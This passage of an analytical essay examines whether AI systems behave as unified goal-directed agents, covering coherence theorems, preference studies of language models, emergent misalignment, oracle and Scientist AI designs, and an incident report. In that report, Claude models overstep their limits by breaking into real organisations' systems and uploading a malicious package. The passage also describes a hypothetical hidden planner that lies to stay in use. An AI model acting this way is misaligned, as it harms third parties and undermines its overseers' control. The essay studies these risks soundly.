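Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function, provided the function can depend on the whole history of the world. Bales uses this point to defend the AI with the apple. It may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three, in which case it paid threepence for exactly the sequence it wanted and benefited from the trades. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes a similar point about airline passengers, who pay to end up back at home and don't feel cheated.

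Any system can be described as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which the system always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to all other histories. By this definition, even a falling stone or a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function. If an AI "acts as if it maximises a utility function" only in this sense, we can't infer whether it will resist being switched off. Such a function wouldn't help prove that the AI is friendly either, because proving that the AI maximises it would only prove that the AI does whatever it does.

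John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replies to this in the discussion *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* He accepts that someone can always invent a utility function afterwards to fit a system's behaviour. But the AI with the apple has still lost threepence, and some systems waste money, energy or other things that people had reason to care about in advance. On this view, the theorems have content once someone has specified what counts as a resource or an outcome.

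That seems right, but the reason for thinking that an AI cares about outcomes has to come from facts about how people build and train AIs, not from the theorem. Shah agrees that there are plausible arguments of that type. He objects that people presented a substantial prediction about engineering as if it followed from mathematics.

### An egg and a wedding album

Even an AI that cares only about outcomes might not rank all of them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, asks why anyone should expect completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps in preferences.

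A gap in preferences is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. The same person, offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. A utility function can't represent this, because it would have to give the egg and the album the same number. The egg with a dollar would then have a higher number, and the person would prefer it to the album. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded, in a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, that allowing for such cases "may even in a way be more realistic".

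One money pump targets gaps in preferences. An AI owns the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The AI has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar charge, so it might accept both offers. It would then have paid a dollar to get its own egg back.

| Album for the egg? | Egg less a dollar for the album? | The AI ends with | Sure loss? |
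|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Not offered | The egg | No |
| Accepts | Refuses | The album | No |
| Accepts | Accepts | The egg less a dollar | Yes |

Thornley points out that the AI can avoid the bottom row by following a simple rule of never choosing anything it likes less than something it turned down earlier. Once it has turned down the full egg for the album, it will refuse the egg less a dollar. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg less a dollar to the album. Thornley proves that the rule never makes the AI act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last offer to the first.

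To follow the rule, an AI must remember what it has turned down. An AI that owned the album from the start, and never had the chance to get the egg without losing a dollar, may accept the egg minus a dollar. Two AIs with identical preferences can therefore hold the same album, receive the same offer and respond differently, without either making a mistake. Anyone verifying such an AI would need to know its past refusals as well as its preferences.

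Thornley also examined the theorems people usually cite to support Omohundro's argument. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns bad choices but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. He found no theorem showing that every agent without a utility function is open to a sure loss.

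Shah answered in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every possible switch between states of the world. If nobody can pump money out of it, and it would pay to go from state A to B and from B to C, then it would go from C back to A only if somebody paid it. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent has a utility function. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed over whether failing to mention completeness was a serious error or a normal simplification. Thornley has the stronger case, since completeness is a large part of what the argument was meant to establish.

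Theorems that assume completeness can't be evidence for it, however many there are. In a passage that Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky compares the coherence theorems to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He thought that people who had worked out how to pump money from a few dozen inconsistent agents would come to share his confidence. For him to be right about gaps in preferences, the gaps would have to make an agent lose something that Thornley's rule doesn't protect.

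### The pizza committee

An agent can avoid every sure loss and still miss easy gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives the example of a cook who won't trade one mushroom for one pepper, or one pepper for two mushrooms. Refusing every trade protects the cook from being traded into a loss, but accepting both would have left the cook with the same number of peppers and one more mushroom.

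Wentworth once argued that gaps in a system's preferences were harmless, and that such a system behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine having to share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If they have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, David vetoes it.

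They could do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that over 300 evenings they would otherwise have each topping 100 times. On 20 of the mushroom evenings somebody offers anchovy, and on 40 of the anchovy evenings somebody offers pepperoni. If both promises held, they would have anchovy on only 80 evenings, which David might not accept. So they draw lots when they sign, and David's promise holds with a probability of one half. On average, 20 evenings now move into anchovy and 20 move out:

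| Topping | Evenings without the contract | Average with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 100 | 80 |
| Anchovy | 100 | 100 |
| Pepperoni | 100 | 120 |

The only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings, which both of them like. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the trick works for any system that prefers B to A and has a gap between each of them and some third option C. A system that can sign contracts or rewrite itself therefore has a reason to fill its gaps, and will keep doing so until it is a utility maximiser.

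They acknowledge several weak points in their argument. John and David need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no lottery that suits both. The two also plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which is odd for a person but makes sense if a designer or a training process fixes the preferences in advance. Real contracts also take resources to negotiate and enforce. According to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, Sami Petersen has since argued that agents with incomplete preferences need not be vulnerable.

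The contract argument is also weaker than a money pump in one respect, because John and David gain only on average, and David may eat less anchovy in any particular month. Whether a system has a reason to accept that trade-off depends on how it treats averages, which the theorem was partly meant to settle.

Even if the argument succeeds, it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to verify the result. If David's promise holds, the committee ends up ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it doesn't, pepperoni and anchovy tie for first place. Two identical committees can therefore end up maximising different utility functions, depending on a draw made after the inspection. This is a pressing problem for some proposals to make AIs accept being shut down, because they rely on lasting gaps in the AI's preferences.

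### Would an AI bother to fix its flaws?

Bales doubts that a capable AI would remove every exploitable flaw even if each of the four axioms had a money pump behind it. (Continuity doesn't. An AI that dreads some disaster might pay a penny to remove a one in ten chance of it, and the same penny to remove a one in a trillion chance. That is strange, but it gets a little safety for its penny, so its loss is not certain.)

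He gives the example of company boards, which operate in highly competitive markets and often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing a city for their headquarters. Alice ranks York first, then Hull, then Leeds. Bob ranks Hull first, then Leeds, then York. Carol ranks Leeds first, then York, then Hull. Hull beats Leeds by two votes to one, Leeds beats York by two to one, and York beats Hull by two to one. Although each director's preferences are consistent, the board's are circular, so it could in principle spend its whole budget moving from city to city. Companies like this survive, presumably because nobody makes them vote on the same question forever, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

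Inconsistent preferences might do an AI no harm until somebody finds the inconsistency, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Even an agent with a perfectly consistent utility function has little protection against exploitation, because a swindler can lie to it about the goods.

Removing every flaw would also take a lot of computation. Forty yes-or-no facts about the world allow for more than a trillion possible states, so an AI that tries to compare all of them in detail will run out of computing power. That effort might do more good elsewhere, such as in learning to spot fraud. An AI with circular preferences also may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers apples to carrots, and the only way to break the circle is to reverse that preference, its successor will pay a penny to replace an apple with a carrot, which is a worse outcome by the original AI's preferences.

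Bales thinks there is still a push towards consistency, strongest in situations that an AI often meets and where somebody might exploit it. He notes that Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion in 2015, that an advanced AI might look consistent to people because it has fixed the flaws they can exploit. This prediction is useful to somebody who has to negotiate with the AI, but less useful for a proof, which also has to cover the flaws that people can't see.

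### Pressure from training

Another argument for consistency needs no theorem about preferences. Developers grade AIs on results, such as whether the parcel arrived or whether the program runs, and keep the versions that do well. Suppose one version of the delivery robot makes 20 trips on a full battery and delivers 20 parcels. Another wastes three of its 20 trips carrying parcels from one depot to another and back, and delivers 17. Training will favour the first version, even if some utility function rates the wasted trips highly. This answers Shah's objection fairly well, because the grading supplies the missing reason for an AI to pursue outcomes. Grace likewise argues for a force towards goal-directed behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

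But training only corrects flaws that affect the grade. A third robot might also deliver 20 parcels, but keep swapping apples, bananas and carrots in a circle if anyone offered them. Nobody offers them during training, so it scores exactly as well as the first robot. A robot could also learn to care about parcels on the streets it trained on and have no settled preferences about anything else. Training is like the rivals in Omohundro's account, who only punish the flaws they find. His prediction of complete consistency relied on an AI that inspects and rewrites itself, so developers who don't let their AIs do this would get less consistent ones.

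There is almost no mathematics of partial consistency. In *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, Wentworth writes that he knows of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent. He adds that none of the classic results starts by assuming that an agent is powerful. They assume a list of properties that a powerful agent may or may not have, and nobody has yet produced a satisfactory mathematical definition of a powerful agent. Whether real AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable is an empirical question.

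### One number per outcome

The dispute matters for verification because a single utility function is a compact description of what a system will choose. Suppose an AI might have to choose between any two of 1,000 outcomes. If it has a utility function, a verifier can work out every choice from 1,000 numbers, including choices between gambles. If its preferences follow no pattern, the verifier has to check each of the 499,500 pairs separately. If it follows Thornley's rule, each choice may also depend on what the AI turned down earlier.

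Omohundro expected an AI to state its goals clearly before it modified itself, so that future versions would serve the same ends. Verifiers could examine those goals if the AI shared them. But the expected utility theorem only shows that a consistent agent acts as if it had a utility function. The agent need not store that function anywhere, and a verifier who infers it from a few thousand choices has only tested the AI on those choices, without proving how it will choose in other cases.

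A proof of friendliness therefore can't assume that an AI has a single goal. If someone designed the AI to have one, the proof would have to show that the finished system acts on it in every case. If the system arrived at its preferences in some other way, the proof would also have to cover any gaps and cycles in those preferences, along with whatever the system might do to remove them. For example, a committee of AIs might be harmless only because its members keep vetoing one another, but by Wentworth and Lorell's argument, the members may all have a reason to agree to give up their vetoes.

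## Do today's AI systems behave as unified agents?

The most capable AIs of 2026 are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but training might produce preferences that fit one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time and told it to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often each model would choose one event over another.

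They then searched for numbers that would reproduce those frequencies. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, each event x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 50 per cent at 0 and 84 per cent at 1. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

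Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a circle like the apple, the banana and the carrot, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

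Some of the fitted values were alarming, such as those that suggested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences were reversed. Omohundro would have predicted this, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that it doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

A ranking without cycles is weak evidence that a model is a unified agent when many of the comparisons are easy. Any system that reliably gives conventional answers will rank a fall in global poverty above a free kayak. A harder test is whether the model keeps the same ranking when the questions change, and whether it acts on that ranking.

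### Adding a fifth option

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that GPT-4o's ranking of lives came from the forced choice. They asked the model about the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

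Mazeika and colleagues had said that the model might deny any such preference if asked outright. They took the forced choices as evidence of a bias hidden behind the model's polite answers, while Khan and colleagues took them as a product of the questionnaire. The neutral answers don't show which interpretation is right, since OpenAI may have trained the model to give them. They also don't show whether the model is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, like the one between the egg and the wedding album. A researcher could test for such a gap by offering the model eleven lives in one country against ten in the other.

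Khan and colleagues also gave opinion surveys to five leading models. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the order bias but also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between all options.

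The trend towards consistency also appears outside hypothetical questions about lives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out whichever task they chose, and corrected for large position biases in several of them. More capable models still had fewer circular preferences and stronger preferences overall. Some of those preferences are hard to trace to anything a developer would have rewarded. Nearly every model's favourite questions were designed by the researchers to elicit the kind of thing models write when they can write anything, and work in real estate ranked near the bottom.

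### Five opinions about the size of cities

A stricter test measures how strong each preference is. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Picking A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break this rule, even though the preferences would not form a circle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied the test to seven models with up to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit.

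In nearly every case, the models broke the rule more often than noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order fixed. One OpenAI model, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several rankings, each consistent, and draw on a different one from answer to answer. If so, the model would resemble the company board whose three directors were each consistent but whose votes together formed a cycle.

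The number of rankings varied widely. For the car dilemmas, the best fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, and the best fit for Gemma 4 31B used one. A single ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. But OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings to account for its answers about which American city has more people. It presumably doesn't have five sets of values about the size of Denver, so at least some of these rankings must come from something else, such as patchy knowledge. (The fitting method is also less reliable when there are five.)

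*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when models estimate what a person wants. If somebody would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, they should be willing to pay £10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' estimates weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could summarise them faithfully.

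### An essay contest for a good cause

A chess-playing robot like Omohundro's would write a better essay if the prize were a thousand games of chess. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for similar behaviour. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near either the top or the bottom of that model's own ranking.

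Judges who didn't know which prize was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked prize 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred the work done after a plea to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time. The work got worse when success was tied to a harmful cause, so the models did respond to some consequences.

This is probably the strongest evidence against the view that *Utility Engineering* had found the goals of these models. A utility function can predict nearly all of a model's answers to a questionnaire yet have no detectable effect on the work it does immediately afterward. A unified agent's preferences should affect both. However, the experiment covered only writing, and a model might act on its ranking where it had more direct control over the outcome.

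### Consistent mistakes and random ones

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, which holds that the more intelligent an entity is, the less it behaves like a unified agent with a single goal. His first evidence was a survey in which four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions, five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are the impressions of eleven people, so they are weak evidence for a general relationship between intelligence and coherence.

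Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea by splitting AI errors into a consistent part and a random part. Suppose an AI writes a program many times over, and four automatic checks examine each attempt. If the AI passes a check with probability q, its error on that check is 1 − q, which splits into

1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q)

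The first term is the consistent part, called squared bias, and the second is the random part, called variance. Averaging over the four checks gives these results for three imaginary AIs:

| Results on the four checks | Error | Consistent part | Random part | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes three, always fails the fourth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each one 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
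| Passes each one 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The first two AIs make the same number of errors, but the first AI's errors are all the same. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. In this example, it is the chance that an AI that has just failed a check would succeed on another attempt.

Researchers ran models at least 30 times on each task. The tasks were science and general-knowledge exam questions, real software bugs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one question about disconnection on almost every run, though they picked this example because it was so variable.

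Their clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had a much larger random share of errors, with similar accuracy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the randomness, but averaging can't reverse an action an AI has already taken, such as deleting a database.

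The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. The random share of the remaining errors fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, an optimisation process moving towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, the consistent part of their error shrank faster than the random part, so the random share rose.

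*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. In its example, a model with a tiny random error and a far tinier consistent one would count as highly incoherent even if it could easily pursue goals that people oppose. The bottom row of the table shows the same problem, with an AI's random share rising towards 100 per cent as it gets better at passing every check. A member of the "Hot Mess" team replied in the comments that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

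The objection is right about size, but it weakens the finding about length less, because accuracy was similar in the long and short attempts, so improving skill can't easily explain the difference. A more serious limit for anyone worried about friendliness is that, in all these tasks, the models were trained towards the answer the researchers considered correct. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, consistent errors will come to dominate as it becomes more capable. Filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces would be an error of that type.

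### A character who talks about crows

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of mostly human text. Different speakers finish their sentences differently, so inferring who is speaking helps the model predict the next word. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models therefore learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to.

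Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers recorded this activity while models played many characters. The main direction along which the characters varied lined up with the difference between the usual Assistant and the other characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 snapshots of one model during its first stage of training and found that such patterns appeared early and stayed stable.

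*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters, with no mention of AI. In some of the stories, helpful and friendly people started talking about crows whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the Assistant picked up the habit. This would be hard to explain if the model kept its Assistant entirely separate from the people in its stories.

In the best-known result of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security holes without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the training had changed what sort of character the Assistant was. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably malicious in other ways, but writing flawed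 code on request can have an innocent purpose, such as teaching a class.

This effect, called emergent misalignment, is widespread but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The training doesn't seem to replace one complete character with another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as a patchwork of many people's characters, which may contain values nobody intended.

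These models are therefore closer to humanlike minds than Yudkowsky's picture of a clean goal system suggests. They absorb traits from examples, as Goertzel hoped an AGI would, and Marks and colleagues recommend putting stories about good AIs into the training data. But a person who takes a job writing shoddy code doesn't usually become cruel about everything else, and people's opinions depend much less on the layout of a questionnaire. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from real human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Better prompts reduced the ratio to about two.

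"Optimiser" describes the models better when they are given a task. Their training includes heavy practice at completing tasks, and a model working through a long one does search for actions that bring the result closer. But the target usually comes from whoever writes the instructions. The character supplies habits and limits, and neither it nor the task amounts to one lasting goal. This combination makes a proof harder, because a verifier would have to cover every task a user might assign, as well as a character that training on a few thousand lines of bad code might alter.

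### Breaking into the wrong computers

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an assessment of four incidents that show how such a system behaves when a task goes wrong. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it broke into real organisations' systems. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

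Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to register the address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Omohundro predicted that agents would seek money and access as steps towards almost any goal, and this model sought both to complete a single exercise.

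Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points partway through the run with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says the models were also reckless. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

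The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it worked out that the internet was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its good behaviour was partly luck. In Hägele's terms, its error was random. Mythos 5 was more consistent. In a replica of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

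Anthropic had an obvious stake in these findings, and it asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. The assessment also left out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Still, what it describes fits the experiments fairly well. The models pursued a single goal very persistently for many hours, but somebody had just given them that goal.

### Why stronger models may be different

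Current models are not unified agents in Omohundro's sense. They express fairly consistent preferences on questionnaires, but these preferences don't reliably guide their other behaviour. They act most like agents within a task. There are several reasons not to assume this will last.

Developers want AIs that can finish longer and longer jobs, so training will favour models that don't lose track halfway through a week's work. Hägele and colleagues found more randomness in longer attempts, but the leading models they tested dated from 2025, and longer training on long tasks might reverse the trend. Such training would not necessarily give a model a goal that lasts from one task to the next, although a developer who wanted an AI to run a company for years might try to build one with such a goal.

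None of these studies tested Omohundro's main mechanism either, in which an AI rewrites itself to remove its inconsistencies. The models only answered questions and carried out tasks. A model with five rankings of whom to save might settle on one if it could choose its successor's training data, and nobody can tell from its present answers which one.

An AI's inconsistency also does little to prevent harm. One commenter on the hot mess critique suggested that Google is less coherent but far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees. A more powerful AI could likewise waste effort on conflicting projects and still do more damage than Mythos 5 did with a single task.

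## Can a powerful optimiser be built that does not act as an agent?

Several researchers have proposed AIs that search for good answers and leave the acting to people, so that there would be less behaviour to verify. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could not have broken into anything by itself if it had only listed commands for a person to type. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this approach to the Singularity Institute in 2012 under the name "tool AI". His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it does not act to maximise any utility.

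*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and a person decides. If somebody asks for a way to prevent human suffering, a tool might list two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The user could then choose the second plan, whereas an agent might start carrying out the first without giving anyone the choice.

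Yudkowsky called such tools "planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and said they would not be easy to make safe. Routes are an easy case because people agree on what makes a route good and can judge one from a map. A plan to cure a disease might have 10,000 steps and countless side effects. If only one step is harmful, a reader who checks 200 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it, so the program has to choose which steps and side effects to show. To choose well, it needs an accurate account of what people care about, which is most of what a specification of friendliness would need.

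*Thinking inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky thought that discussions of oracles usually assumed an unfriendly agent locked in a box, which was not what he had in mind. However, some of the problems don't depend on confinement. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, and that people can misuse even a safe one.

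In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single mind. One service might design a vaccine, another might look for side effects, and people would decide which trials to run. A bounded task is easier to specify than friendliness, but the specifications don't cover what the services will do in combination. Good services would also make it easier for somebody to assemble an agent. Drexler accepted this concern, and in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that he assumes the importance of worries about agents.

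### A forecast that breaks a bank

An oracle can change the world even if it never gives advice, because people react to its predictions. Suppose an AI publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 20 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it is 20 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 99 per cent.

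Suppose also that the developers score each forecast when the month ends. They count failure as 1 and survival as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Two of these forecasts are perfectly accurate, and the one that destroys the bank has the lower penalty because near-certain events are easier to predict. If developers train the AI on these scores, they reward it for starting bank runs, even if it has no hostility toward the bank and can only publish forecasts.

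Other forecasts become false because people act on them. If a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home and a forecast of clear roads brings them all out, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once people have read it.

### Explaining people without imitating them

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed a design with colleagues in 2025 that tries to remove this incentive. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed version, in which the inference machine is called the Predictor. Applied to the bank, it would work like this:

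1. **Sort the data.** A program rewrites every document as either a fact or a record of somebody saying something. Measurements, the output of executed code and proved theorems count as facts. A speech in which the bank's chairman calls it sound becomes "the chairman said that the bank was sound".
2. **Propose explanations.** A component called the Explainer suggests unobserved statements that might account for the records, such as "the bank is short of cash". When somebody makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its suggestions.
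3. **Infer.** The Predictor estimates how probable each explanation is and averages over them to answer a question.
4. **Check the answer.** Ordinary code, the "scaffold", asks the Predictor how likely some listed harm is if it releases the answer, and how likely if it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm too much, the scaffold returns "noprediction". This check is the guardrail.

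The third step aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the data. Suppose 10 per cent of banks are short of cash. Chairmen of such banks give reassuring speeches in 60 per cent of months, and other chairmen in 20 per cent. After a reassuring speech, the probability that the bank is short of cash is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

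The Predictor treats the chairman's speech as a warning sign, whereas a system that imitated him would repeat that the bank was sound. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the bank is short of cash. If a bank that is short of cash has a 17 per cent chance of failing this month, and any other bank has a 1 per cent chance, the probability of failure is 0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 1 = 5 per cent. In the same way, the Predictor treats a story about a robot that refuses to be switched off as evidence about the story's author, and need not copy the robot.

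Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent would both be accurate, so honesty doesn't determine which to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the scaffold, whose rules people can read and audit. If its designers have listed the bank's failure as a harm, the guardrail allows the 5 per cent forecast and blocks the 99 per cent one, because publishing the higher forecast would raise the odds of failure from 1:19 to 99:1, a factor of 1,881.

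The guardrail can also block a true answer. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they will, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure will cause harm, so the guardrail withholds it. However, if the system answers freely about recipes that don't work, the user could take a refusal as a sign that this one might.

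### Keeping results out of training

The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it publishes an answer can count for or against it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. This property removes the reward for starting a bank run, but only if people also don't choose between finished versions by their record after release. Even if developers follow that rule, their customers might break it, because a forecasting service that had started several bank runs would have a better record than its rivals and would presumably win more business.

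Bengio and colleagues also state the idea as a symmetry. If the past gives no reason to distinguish a future from its mirror image, the Predictor must treat the two alike. In their example, a marker starts at 0 on a line and moves left or right at each step, and the published forecasts influence which way it goes. Under the symmetry, the forecasts can't pull the marker left or right when it is at 0, so they can't steer it to +5 from every position. They can still keep pushing it back towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A predictor that holds things still therefore passes this test, which is a weakness because things that hold still are easy to predict.

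### A planner inside the predictor

Training searches an enormous number of possible networks for one that predicts well. To predict a chess player's next move, a network may have to search for good moves, so training can produce a planner inside a system that nobody designed to plan. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. A planner that only simulates chess players is harmless, but a planner might also have a goal of its own. It could then answer nearly every question accurately to stay in use, and lie when lying would serve its goal.

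Bengio and colleagues reply with a theorem. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail, raise the odds of a listed harm above a limit that the designers set. Among random networks with roughly the same training error, some share will be dangerous, and R is the largest such share at any level of error. C is the most that training can multiply that share. At every stage of training,

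probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C is finite and does not establish the size of either number. The case for safety depends on separate arguments that both are small.

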